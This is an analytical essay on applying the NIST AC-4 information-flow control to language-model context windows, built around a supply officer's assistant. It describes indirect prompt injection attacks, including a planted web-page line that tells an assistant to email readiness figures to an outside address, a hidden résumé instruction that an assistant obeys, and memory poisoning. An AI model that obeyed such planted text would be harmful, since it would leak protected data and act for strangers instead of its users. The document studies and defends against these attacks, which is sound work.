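# Applying the NIST AC-4 information flow control to language-model context windows

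## What AC-4 says and what a context window holds

AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", is a security control from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for United States federal information systems. It requires a system to enforce its owner's rules about where information may travel. NIST's examples are mostly network components, such as firewalls, web proxies, and devices that pass messages between networks.

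Federal agencies can now run applications built on large language models, programs that take in text and write a continuation of it. Such an application combines its own instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the output of software tools into a single text, which engineers call the context window. The model reads all of this text when it produces its next output, and any part can affect what it writes. A rule like "this report must not leave the agency" is easy to state for a file and a mail server, but much harder to apply once the report is in the same text as a web page written by a stranger.

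### The catalog around the control

AC-4 belongs to the access control (AC) family in Special Publication (SP) 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog of safeguards, or controls. Many controls have optional enhancements, numbered in brackets, so AC-4(1) is the first enhancement of AC-4. The catalog is in its fifth revision, and NIST issued a minor update, Release 5.2.0, in August 2025, whose list of changes does not include AC-4.

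No agency is expected to implement the whole catalog. It starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls. In a companion volume, SP 800-53B, NIST sets out three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The agency rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and the worst of those ratings decides: one moderate and two lows make a moderate-impact system. (National security systems follow separate guidance, though their owners may draw on the same controls.)

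The agency then tailors the baseline. It removes controls that do not apply, substitutes comparable ones where necessary, adds others, fills in the blanks that NIST leaves open, and records its reasons. An overlay is tailoring done in advance for a particular technology or community. An assessor then examines the controls and finds each one satisfied or not satisfied. An official uses those findings to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the system may operate.

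### What the base control requires

NIST's AC-4 control requires a system to apply "approved authorizations" whenever information moves inside the system or passes between it and a connected one. The authorizations must follow from policies on information flow, and the catalog leaves the organization to define those policies.

Most of the substance goes into that blank, where the agency writes its own policy stating which flows are allowed. NIST does not list forbidden flows. Under NIST's tailoring rules, the agency's wording becomes a permanent part of the control. Two agencies can therefore both pass AC-4 and have very different protection. An agency whose policy covers only network ports could satisfy AC-4 with a well-configured firewall, but the same firewall would not satisfy a policy that also covered what an AI assistant may put in an email.

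In its discussion of the control, NIST writes that flow control concerns "where information can travel", as opposed to who may access it, and applies without regard to later accesses. Another control, AC-3, "Access Enforcement", covers who may access what. Under AC-3, a clerk may be allowed to open a file that AC-4 forbids anyone to send to an outside network.

NIST's examples of flow restrictions are concrete:

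- blocking outside traffic that claims to come from inside the organization
- keeping export-controlled information from crossing the internet unencrypted
- refusing web requests that do not come from the internal proxy server
- limiting transfers between organizations according to the structure and content of the data

Enforcement usually happens in a boundary device that applies rules to packet headers or message content. But AC-4's discussion section also mentions one-way hardware, checks on write permission before a system accepts data from another system, and trustworthy mechanisms for regrading, which means an authorized change of label. It also calls for organizations to consider how far they can trust the filtering and inspection mechanisms. In principle, none of this is specific to networks. The requirement covers flows "within the system", and on any ordinary reading, an application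 that pastes a document into a model's input is moving information within a system. It is less obvious what else counts as a flow once the text is inside the model.

### Thirty enhancements, one of them in a baseline

AC-4 has 30 enhancements. They are numbered up to 32, but NIST has withdrawn (16) and (18) and moved their content into other text. The 30 can be grouped fairly well by function.

| Function | Enhancements | What they ask for |
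|---|---|---|
| Decide by label or identity | (1), (6), (17), (19) | Compare the labels of information, source and destination; use and check metadata; authenticate both ends of a transfer |
| Keep flows apart | (2), (7), (21), (22) | Protected processing domains, one-way hardware, separate paths, access without transfer |
| Inspect or change content | (4), (5), (8), (10)–(15), (23)–(25) | Filters that block, strip, modify or quarantine data; limits on formats and embedded files; rebuilding data in a normalized form |
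| Make the filtering dependable | (26)–(32) | Logs of filter results, independent filters, a pipeline that data cannot bypass |
| Adapt or hand over the decision | (3), (9), (20) | Rules that change with conditions, human review, approved products |

The first of these, AC-4(1), is closest to textbook information flow control. It uses security attributes, or labels, bound to a piece of information, its source or its destination. The mechanism compares the labels to decide whether to allow the flow. In NIST's example, a destination labeled Secret may receive information labeled Secret but not information labeled Top Secret. AC-4(8) instead calls for policy filters that examine the data itself, checking, for example, file types, field lengths, particular words or hidden content.

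NIST's discussion notes that enhancements (3) to (32) "primarily address cross-domain solution needs", though some of the enhancements in the table may also suit language-model applications. A cross-domain solution is a product that controls the passage of information between security domains. Each domain is a set of components and information with its own security policy. The typical case is a high-assurance guard between two networks of different classification. NIST adds that ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities.

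Fifteen of AC-4's thirty enhancements open with the condition that information is moving between different security domains. An agency that treats its whole AI assistant as one domain could argue that none of the fifteen applies inside it. The strength of that argument depends on whether one context window can hold several domains.

The baselines are thinner still. This is what NIST's table for the access control family has for AC-4 and the two other controls most relevant to it:

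| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-4, base control | no | yes | yes |
| AC-4(4), encrypted information | no | no | yes |
| All other AC-4 enhancements | no | no | no |
| AC-16, security and privacy attributes | no | no | no |
| AC-25, reference monitor | no | no | no |

AC-16 covers attaching labels to information and keeping them attached. AC-25 requires a reference monitor, a small tamperproof mechanism that checks every access. AC-16, AC-25, AC-4(1) and AC-4(8) are not in any baseline.

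An agency can fully implement AC-4 on a moderate-impact system without document labels or content filters. If it wants either, it can add the relevant enhancement during tailoring or write a flow policy that nobody could enforce without them. In the second case, the base control already requires them in effect, so an assessor cannot determine what AC-4 requires of a system from the baseline alone.

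AC-4(4), the only enhancement included in a baseline, requires that encrypted information not bypass the flow control mechanisms. NIST extends "encryption" here to encoded data that the filters do not recognize. This makes the enhancement relevant to language models, which can write text in many encodings on request.

NIST also lists circumstances that the baselines do not address and that will probably call for additional controls. These include systems that communicate across security domains, and information that needs specialized protection under a law, regulation or policy. A government assistant that reads both protected reports and public web pages fits the second description and, depending on where one draws the domain boundaries, perhaps the first.

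### What NIST has published for AI systems

An overlay would be a natural place for NIST to explain how AC-4 applies to a language model, and NIST is developing a series of overlays. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, multi-agent systems, and security controls for developers. In October 2026, the project took a new name and began to write "SI" for "AI" under an executive order.

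Only the predictive case has any text so far. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for it in January, for discussion at a workshop. Predictive AI here means models that forecast or score. The outline's two scenarios are predicting equipment failures from sensor data and screening job candidates' resumes. The outline assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, and so already has AC-4 in some form. The overlay's proposed list of about sixty controls and enhancements does not include AC-4.

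How much should one read into that? Not much, I think most practitioners would say, since NIST calls the list incomplete and invites additions.

No survey backs that guess about practitioners, but the outline's contents give it some support. AC-4's place in the moderate baseline doesn't explain why NIST left it out, because AC-3 and AC-6 ("Least Privilege") are in that baseline too, and both are on the list. The list also covers AC-4's concerns through several closely related controls: SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration; SI-10(5), on restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats; and SI-15, on filtering output.

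NISTIR 8605B, on generative AI, and 8605D, on agents, would be the most relevant volumes for context windows. The January outline scheduled the first drafts in the series, the overview and the predictive volume, for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, with the rest to follow through 2026 and 2027. When NIST updated the project page on October 20, 2026, the outline was still the only overlay text there. Until 8605B and 8605D appear, an agency that wants to apply AC-4 to a language-model assistant has to work out how from the catalog.

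### How an application fills the window

For example, a supply officer at a federal agency might use an assistant on a system that the agency rates as moderate-impact. The assistant's context window would hold five pieces of text.

| | Text | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|
| S | System prompt, the standing instructions for the assistant | The application's developers |
| U | The officer's request | The officer |
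| D | A readiness report | Agency staff |
| W | A vendor's public web page | The vendor, or anyone who can alter the page |
| T | Output of an inventory tool | The inventory database and whoever enters its records |

D is controlled unclassified information, which means it is not classified but law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for safeguards on it. The assistant can show its output on the officer's screen, email it to colleagues, or email it to people outside the agency.

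Suppose the officer wants to know whether a vendor can deliver pump seals in time for the units that need them. The window fills up like this:

1. The application begins the text with S and a description of the tools the model may ask for: a web fetch, an inventory query and an email function.
2. The officer types U, and the application adds it.
3. A retrieval component searches the agency's files, finds D and pastes it in.
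4. The application sends everything to the model. The model writes a short structured request for the vendor's page. Ordinary code recognizes the request, fetches the page and appends W.
5. The application calls the model again, now with the longer text. The model asks for current stock levels, the inventory tool runs, and the application appends T.
6. On the third call the model reads S, U, D, W and T together. It writes an answer for the screen, or a request to send an email.

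Before each call, software breaks the text into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words, and adds marker tokens to the same sequence to show where each part begins and ends. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a tool's output, but this learned tendency can fail. Nothing in the sequence stops a sentence in W from working as an instruction.

The model in this design also keeps no memory between calls. The application sends the whole text each time, so W remains in the window for every later call unless code removes it. To fetch a page or send an email, the model writes a request, and the application's code carries it out. Everything that enters the window, and every action that results from it, passes through ordinary software.

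### The planted line

Now suppose someone has added an instruction to the vendor's page for any assistant reading it to email the current readiness figures to an outside address, so that the vendor can "confirm priority".

This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in a document, page or tool output as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, likewise places the instructions in content that an agent retrieves, such as documents, tool results, web pages or tickets. According to the OECD's policy catalog, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of that taxonomy, which focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a separate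 index for them. Comments are open until December 18.

*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported in August that the broader class of prompt injection attacks still heads OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, even though incidents have been limited. OWASP is a nonprofit that works on software security.

If the attack works, the model's third output is a request to email figures from D to a stranger. AC-3 permits every access involved. The officer may read the readiness report, and the assistant acts for the officer. The web proxy allows the vendor's page. The assistant may send outside email because the officer regularly writes to vendors. The problem is the route the information took, which AC-4 covers.

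Whether AC-4 forbids that route depends on how the agency filled in the blank. A flow policy for this assistant might contain two rules:

- Information from the readiness report may go to the officer's screen and to colleagues, but to no outside address.
- Text from public web pages may not determine whether an email goes out, to whom, or with what in it.

The first reads like a conventional AC-4 rule, with a source, a destination and a prohibition, although the model can paraphrase the figures and make them hard to recognize. The second is less conventional because the outgoing email may contain no words from the vendor's page. In the everyday sense, nothing would then have traveled from W to the outside address, even though the email would not have existed without W.

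## What counts as an information flow inside a context window

Whether the second rule belongs in an AC-4 policy depends on what "flow" means, and the text of AC-4 does not define the word. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have used it in a technical sense that is wider than the everyday one, because it includes cases where information flows without anyone copying it.

### Two classical definitions

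Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) describes a system as a set of objects that hold information, such as files or program variables, and a set of processes that act on them. Every object has a security class, such as "secret" or "medical". Information flows from class A to class B whenever information in A affects the value of information in B. The policy is a relation between classes, written A → B when information in A may flow into B.

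The model also needs a rule for programs that combine information. If a program computes a value from an object of class A and an object of class B, the value belongs to the combined class A ⊕ B. The program may store it in an object of class C only if A ⊕ B → C. Under a few mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single lowest class above both. For instance, a value computed from a medical record and a financial record belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may go only to objects whose class includes both.

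Denning's paper defines information flow by its effects, but covers only transfers that result from operations such as copying, assignment, input and output, and message sending. It leaves out covert channels, such as a process that signals to another by slowing the machine down. Anyone who tries to apply AC-4 to a language model runs into the same difference between a broad definition of flow and a narrower scope.

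Even ordinary operations can have effects that are hard to see. Denning distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones, and a short program can contain both:

```
report_copy = readiness      # explicit flow

urgent = False
if readiness < 60:
    urgent = True            # implicit flow
```

The first line copies the readiness figure. The other lines don't, but anyone who can read `urgent` afterward learns whether the figure is below 60. If the figure is 75, the last line never runs and `urgent` stays False, which shows that the figure is not below 60. An implicit flow therefore exists whether or not the program executes the statement that depends on the condition.

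A year later, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, by Denning and Denning, turned these ideas into a check that a compiler could run on a program's text to prove that nonconfidential results cannot depend on confidential inputs. The check needs readable statements and conditions, but a language model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, so the check would have little to analyze.

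Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, approached the problem from the other end, by stating what must have no effect on what. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. To make this exact, take any sequence w of commands that users give to a machine. Write w∖G for the same sequence with every command from group G deleted, and out(u, w) for what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with a second group, H, if

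out(u, w) = out(u, w∖G) for every sequence w and every user u in H.

This property is noninterference. In their scheme, a security policy is a set of such statements, and they expected policies to differ because organizations have different security needs. AC-4 similarly leaves a blank for the agency's own policy. In the supply officer's case, the vendor would not interfere with the assistant's outside email if the assistant would send the same emails with all the vendor's edits to the page deleted, but the planted line breaks that condition.

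### A definition for models that choose at random

Goguen and Meseguer's machine always gives the same output for the same commands. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the application usually draws one at random. The definition then has to compare probabilities. Let X be one part of the context window, Y an output, and c everything else in the window. X flows to Y if, for some fixed c, there are two versions of X, x and x′, such that

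P(Y | x, c) ≠ P(Y | x′, c).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant sends an outside email 1 percent of the time with an honest vendor page and 30 percent of the time with the planted line, while S, U, D and T stay the same. Then W flows to the email, even in the 70 percent of runs with the planted line that send no email, because the definition concerns probabilities rather than single results. For the same reason, a tester needs many paired runs to find a small difference.

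Holding the rest of the window fixed is important for separating information flow from information sharing. McLean draws this distinction in *Security Models and Information Flow* and warns that the causal factors are tricky to handle. In the example, the readiness report D and the inventory output T might both contain the number 40 because agency staff took it from the same database. An email that mentions 40 pumps then shares information with D, even if the model took the number from T. Changing D while holding T fixed would show whether D affected the email.

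### Why any output can depend on everything before it

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. In most current models, the layers contain an operation called attention, through which each position in the text takes in information from other positions. For position i, the layer computes a query, qᵢ. For each position j it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The result for position i is a weighted sum of the values:

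zᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and both sums run only over positions up to and including i. That restriction is the causal mask: a position takes in itself and earlier positions, never later ones. An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every earlier token receives some weight, however small. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last position, which by then has drawn on the whole window. Once the application appends the new token, the following prediction draws on that as well. (Some models limit certain layers to nearby tokens, but successive layers can still relay information from farther back.)

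The mask does rule out a flow from W to the model's request for the vendor's page, because the model made that request before W was in the window. Anything the model writes after W enters the window may depend on W. Measurement is needed to tell whether a particular word does, since a contribution can be too small to matter, or two can cancel out.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) propose such a measurement in *GIF*. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage and computes how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Near the given text, it treats the model as a noisy linear channel, whose output is a matrix A times the input plus standard random noise. The information that gets through such a channel is ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ), where τ sets the size of the input changes. A larger A means the output is more sensitive to the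 input, so the flow is larger.

In the main example, a hiring assistant has instructions to advance only candidates with five years of relevant experience. An applicant with two years of experience in a different programming language hides an instruction in their résumé telling the assistant to recommend them at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant complies. Of the information flow into the recommendation, the method attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to everything else.

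The method found nearly all the violations on three agent benchmarks, but it matched GPT-5.5 as a judge only when a smaller model reviewed what it had flagged. Štorek and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that, under certain regularity assumptions, the measure does not undercount the flow from small changes. But an attacker can make a large change, such as replacing the whole page, so a low score for the current W gives little assurance about later versions.

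### Three readings of AC-4

The wording of AC-4 can support at least three readings of "flow". On the transfer reading, a flow is a movement of information from one component to another:

1. NIST describes flow control as regulating where information can travel, and refers to "designated sources and destinations" and to "the information path".
2. The examples in the control's discussion are movements between components that an administrator can name, such as a web request that has to come from a proxy server.
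3. Between a token of W and a token of the answer there are no such components, only arithmetic inside one program.
4. So AC-4 covers what enters the context window and what leaves the model, and nothing in between.

The influence reading takes the word in Denning's sense:

1. AC-4 covers flow "within the system", and the model is part of the system.
2. In the theory of secure systems, information flows wherever one thing affects another.
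3. Every part of the window can affect the output.
4. So every part of the window has a flow to the output, and each of those flows needs an authorization.

NIST's list of related controls gives this reading weak support. It includes SC-4, on information in shared resources, and SC-31, on covert channels, and both concern information that gets across without an ordinary transfer. But NIST may have given those problems their own controls precisely to keep them out of AC-4. An example under AC-4(1) is better evidence because it concerns the mixture itself. In the example, a dataset of personal information has a tag that restricts combining it with other kinds of data.

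The action reading starts from enforcement:

1. AC-4 requires a system to "enforce approved authorizations", and a system can enforce a rule only where it can allow or refuse something.
2. NIST refers to "designated policy enforcement points" between connected systems.
3. In a language-model application, the comparable points are sinks, the destinations where a flow takes effect, such as an outgoing email or a database write.
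4. What reaches a sink can depend on a source without containing any of its words, as implicit flows show.
5. So AC-4 covers any dependence of an action on a source, and ignores dependence that reaches no action.

Papers on language-model agents often state their rules in this form. For example, *SPA* (2026) describes integrity as the requirement that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs.

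Of the three, the transfer reading is closest to NIST's wording. The fourth premise of the action reading comes from theory, and nothing in AC-4 states it or excludes it. The readings come apart on cases like these:

| Case | Transfer reading | Influence reading | Action reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model paraphrases D in an outside email | Flow, if the policy covers content as well as wording | Flow | Flow |
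| The application retrieves W and the model ignores it | Flow into the window only | Flow, if another version of W could change the output | Flow, if another version of W could change an action |
| W causes the model to refuse the officer's request | No flow beyond the window | Flow | Flow only if the policy counts withheld actions |
| W causes the model to choose the email tool | No flow beyond the window | Flow | Flow |
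| The assistant saves a note based on W and reads it in the next session | Separate flows into and out of memory | Flow from W to the later output | Flow to the memory write and to any later action that depends on the note |

Paraphrase is the easiest case to classify, though it is one of the hardest to detect. If D gives readiness as 61 percent and the email reads "about three units in five", information has flowed from D to the email, even though a search for the report's wording would find nothing.

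Even if the model ignores the page in one run, information may still be able to flow from it, because noninterference covers every version of the page that could have been there. Someone could later plant a persuasive line in a page that has none now. To show that W has no flow to the email, an agency would need a design in which no version of W could affect the email, such as one where ordinary code fixes the recipient and the text before the page arrives.

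A refusal can do harm in two ways. W might contain a false notice that the seals are under export restrictions and that assistants must not discuss them, and the officer would get no answer. Withholding an action can also reveal D. If the assistant writes to the vendor only when readiness is below 60 percent, the vendor can learn something about readiness when no message arrives, just as a reader of `urgent` can learn something when the last line does not run.

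In the memory case, the application's code writes a note to storage and pastes it into a later window. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lists this among the attacks on agents, since memory can carry a poisoned state from one session to the next. Both transfers are visible, but in the second the source appears to be the agency's own memory store, and nothing connects the note with a stranger's web page unless a label has stayed attached to it.

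### What the blank lets an agency choose

The transfer reading lets prompt injection through. Suppose the planted line made the assistant email the vendor an order for 500 seals. The policy allowed both the incoming page and the outgoing email, and the order contains nothing secret and perhaps no words from W.

An agency can handle some of this with transfer rules alone. For example, its policy could forbid a session from sending any email outside the agency once text from a public web page has entered the window, and ordinary code can detect both events.

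*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a theorem about a rule of this kind. The rule permanently revokes the tools that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Under the rule, every leak the agent has on any finite run is one the reference agent also has. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. In the example, the rule would limit the assistant considerably, because it could no longer write to the vendor after reading the vendor's page.

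Critics usually object that the influence reading forbids almost every useful mixture. The officer wants to know whether the vendor can deliver in time, and an answer that W could not influence would be worthless. Dongol calls noninterference too strong for agents for this reason, and Štorek and colleagues report that cautious labeling marks nearly all later text as tainted. Goguen and Meseguer made a related complaint in 1982 that tracing every potential flow leaves an analyst with many cases that cannot occur.

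But the influence reading determines only which flows need an authorization, and an agency could still authorize most of them. The policy could allow W to influence the answer on the officer's screen but forbid it to influence the recipient of an email. It could also limit W's influence to a set number of bits, if the agency trusted the measurement. With enough exceptions like the one for the on-screen answer, the policy becomes hard to tell apart from one written on the action reading.

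The action reading can miss false text shown to a person. W might lead the assistant to write that a competitor's seals failed a safety test, and the officer might then cancel the competitor's order by phone. The assistant ran no tool, so there was no action to check. The recommendation in the hiring example is the same kind of output if a manager reads it and makes the decision.

Here the agency can list the screen as a sink and might then require that text from public pages appear there only with its source attached. The officer would at least know that the claim came from the vendor's own page. AC-4 could not ensure that the claim is true, since a flow rule concerns where information comes from and where it goes.

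For an assistant like the officer's, the action reading, with the screen counted as a sink, is probably the best choice. It can express both sample rules, and it puts each check where ordinary code can perform it. But the agency has to write this choice into the blank, because if the policy only forbids "unauthorized flows", an assessor could reasonably use the transfer reading and pass a system in which a stranger's web page can trigger orders.

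### Whether other controls already cover injection

Other controls in the NIST catalog look better suited to this problem than AC-4, so one could object to using AC-4 here. The most obvious alternative is SI-10(6), "Injection Prevention", which requires an organization to "prevent untrusted data injections". NIST suggests doing this with parameterized interfaces, which keep data separate from code so that data cannot change the meaning of a command, and output escaping, which marks the data that a parser can trust.

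Both methods work well for databases, where the parser treats a parameter as data whatever it contains. A language model has no such parser for the text it reads. A parameterized interface around the email function would still be useful because it would prevent a malformed address from corrupting the mail command, but the model could supply a well-formed address that a stranger chose.

SI-15, "Information Output Filtering", requires checking that a program's output matches the expected content. NIST has in mind attacks that produce visibly odd results, such as a database dump on a web page. An email to a vendor about pump seals is normal output for this assistant, so a filter that examines only the email cannot determine whether the officer or the vendor's page prompted it.

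AC-6, "Least Privilege", limits users and processes to the access they need for their tasks. It would justify removing the email function from an assistant that never needs it. This assistant needs the function because the officer regularly writes to vendors, and the attack uses that privilege.

AC-3 permits every access in the example, but its enhancement AC-3(3), "Mandatory Access Control", comes much closer to AC-4. AC-3(3) prevents a subject with access to information from passing it to unauthorized subjects or objects. NIST's examples are the Bell–LaPadula policy, which protects confidentiality, and the Biba policy, which protects integrity. An agency could write the first sample rule under AC-3(3), and perhaps the second. Doing so would be demanding, because the policy must apply uniformly to all the subjects and objects it covers, through a mechanism that meets the reference monitor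 concept.

AC-4 adds a rule about a source and a destination together. Such a rule can allow an email that results from the officer's request and forbid the same email when it results from the vendor's page. An agency would still be unwise to drop the other controls, since some are cheap and would stop cruder attacks before any flow rule applied.

### Flow in programs that call a model

The definitions so far cover a single call to a model. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines flow for whole programs that call models repeatedly. The paper's LLMbda calculus is a small programming language based on the lambda calculus, a minimal theory of functions. A program in it can send the model a message, receive a reply, run the reply as code, branch off a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear the conversation.

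Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. In the simplest version, a label is any combination of U, for untrusted, and S, for secret. The conversation's label covers everything the program has sent, and each reply takes on that label. The calculus therefore assumes that anything in the conversation may have influenced the reply, without looking inside the model. This is the influence reading for a single call. Checks at the tools then follow the action reading. For instance, an email function can refuse any subject or body whose label includes U.

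Another label, the program-counter label, records which information has affected what the program does next. Inside a branch that tests a secret, this label includes S. If code in the branch would add a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program. Relabeling the conversation as secret and continuing would not be enough, because the conversation would stay public on runs that skipped the branch, and an observer could infer the secret from that.

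The main theorem compares two starting points that look the same to a given observer, although the information hidden from that observer may differ. Let μ and ν be the probability distributions over what the observer sees in each case. A program can stop without a result, so the probabilities in each may add up to less than one. The theorem states that a third distribution ω exists, also with a total of at most one, such that

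μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every outcome.

If the program always finishes in both cases, this implies that μ and ν are equal, which is the definition of no flow in the probabilistic sense above. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If those probabilities are 10 and 6 percent, the distance is at most 0.08.

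Garby and colleagues construct ω using a modified way of running the program that substitutes an empty result as soon as a label exceeds what the observer may see. This version behaves identically for both starting points and finishes at least as often as the original. The theorem holds for every program in the calculus, including those that run code the model writes. The proof and the interpreter that calls the model are both written in Lean, a proof-checking language, so the theorem applies to the software that actually runs.

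The guarantee depends on correct labels at the data sources and on checks at the tools. Practical tasks need exceptions, so the calculus has an `endorse` operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement can let an attacker's text past the integrity checks, but a second theorem shows that it cannot cause a leak of secrets.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted attacks. The attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A flow rule could have prevented these failures only by refusing payment instructions from any such file. In runs without attacks, removing endorsement reduced the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

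Some systems avoid part of this cost by not tracking control dependence, meaning the effect of information on which step a program takes. FIDES, for one, leaves it out of its confidentiality guarantee. The following program shows how much can then escape:

```
copy = 0
for b in [64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1]:
    if readiness & b:        # is this binary digit 1?
        copy = copy + b
send_email(outside, copy)
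```

Every number added to `copy` is a constant in the program, so a tracker that follows only explicit flows treats the result as public. But the condition in each step of the loop leaks one binary digit of the readiness percentage, and after seven steps `copy` equals the percentage.

Even a tracker that follows conditions can miss a flow through a branch that the program skips. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, a defense that separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. In their example, a variable keeps its public label because the program skips the assignment that would have raised the label. The variable's value still reveals whether an account balance is above a threshold.

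They describe a guarantee that ignores control as weakest "where data and control are interchangeable", and such places are common in applications built on language models. The officer's assistant might ask the model whether the units need seals urgently, then fetch one of two fixed supplier pages depending on the reply. Although both addresses are public constants, the supplier could work out from its server log which reply the model gave, and so learn something about the readiness report.

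## Whether one context window can hold separate security domains

An agency could prevent many of these flows by keeping the readiness report and the vendor's page apart. Several NIST controls deal with separation, but the agency has to decide where the assistant's domains begin and end before it can tell whether AC-4's fifteen cross-domain enhancements are relevant.

### Where one domain ends

NIST's *security domain* glossary entry collects definitions from several publications. For SP 800-53, a security domain is one that "implements a security policy and is administered by a single authority". The same catalog defines a plain "domain" as a set of resources, together with the users and processes that may access them under a common policy. (It also calls a domain an "environment or context", but that has nothing to do with context windows.)

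By this definition, the vendor's web server is in a different domain from the agency's system, since the vendor runs it under its own rules. Information crosses between domains when the assistant fetches the page. It is harder to say whether information crosses again when the application pastes W into a prompt that already holds D.

The case for a second crossing depends on policy. The agency has to keep D inside, and it has no reason to trust W. If it writes separate rules for the two, they are in different domains, because domains are distinguished by their policies. In its discussion of AC-4, NIST also warns that a transfer between systems in domains with different policies may violate one of those policies. Something similar happens in the context window, where W can reach both D and the email function.

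A security domain consists of resources and the entities that may use them, and a passage in a prompt has no access rights. When two passages share a context window, the same application reads both, under the same administrator. A single policy can also treat two kinds of information differently without splitting the system into two domains.

The wording better supports the case against a second crossing. This helps the agency less than it might expect, because the fetch and any outside email still cross a boundary. If the agency had selected AC-4(15), which requires a check for unsanctioned information, it would have to run that check on W at the fetch. One could object that every web request from a federal network would then be a cross-domain transfer, which is probably broader than NIST intended. The agency can resolve this by naming its domains in the flow policy.

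### Three controls on separation

AC-4(2), "Processing Domains", requires protected processing domains. These are processing spaces, and the system controls how they interact with each other. This requirement doesn't depend on the glossary's definition. NIST's example is domain and type enforcement, in which the system assigns each process to a domain and each piece of information to a type. Rules determine which domains may access which types, which domains may signal each other, and when a process may move to another domain.

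D and W would be in separate processing domains only if the system processed each apart from the other, but a single call to the model is one computation over the whole window. The causal mask provides some separation because D comes before W, so nothing in W can change the values the model computes at D's positions. But the model writes its answer after both passages and draws on both.

A developer could change the attention mask so that the answer, and everything it draws on, is computed without W. The result would be much the same as if the application had left W out of the prompt, which would amount to using a second context window.

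AC-4(21), "Physical or Logical Separation of Information Flows", has looser wording. The agency chooses the mechanism and the types of information to separate, and NIST's stated aim is to keep information from mixing in transit. The markers between segments hardly count as logical separation, since the model combines the passages anyway. The application can meet AC-4(21) until it assembles the prompt, for example by retrieving D over an internal connection and W through the web proxy. After the model responds, the application can also send internal and outside email by separate routes.

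SC-4, "Information in Shared System Resources", requires a system to prevent unintended transfers of information through resources that several users share. NIST intends it to stop one user from reading what a previous user left in memory or storage. The control does not cover covert channels, or components with only one user or role. D and W are in the window at the same time, for the same officer, so SC-4 does not separate them. It would apply if text from one officer's session appeared in another's.

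Its enhancement SC-4(2) is more useful here. It covers systems that explicitly switch between classification levels or security categories, and requires them to prevent unauthorized transfers according to the organization's procedures. An agency could use it to require an empty context window whenever the assistant switches from protected reports to public pages, but the officer's question needs both the reports and the pages.

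### Two models and a controller

An application can use both sources by giving each its own context window in a separate call. The two calls are separate computations, even if the same model handles both. Each context can then be a processing domain under AC-4(2) if ordinary code controls what passes between them. The agency could also declare them separate security domains, since nothing in the glossary prevents one authority from administering two.

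Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the best-known design of this kind. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is regular software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are as follows:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email and assigns it the name $VAR1.
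2. The controller fetches the email and stores the text under that name. The privileged model never receives the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the reply as $VAR2, and reports only that the summary is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

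An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the model that reads the email cannot send anything. Willison allows one exception to the rule against passing text back. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of them and pass it on. This resembles AC-4(14), which requires filters with fully enumerated formats for transfers between domains.

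Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the design. Text on the screen can still trick the user into, for instance, pasting encoded private data into an attacker's website.

### A planner that sees only trusted results

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes f-secure, a system with a similar split. Its planner is a language model that writes one structured step at a time. Each step names a tool or another model and refers to earlier results by number. A rule-based executor runs the step, and a security monitor controls whether the planner receives the result.

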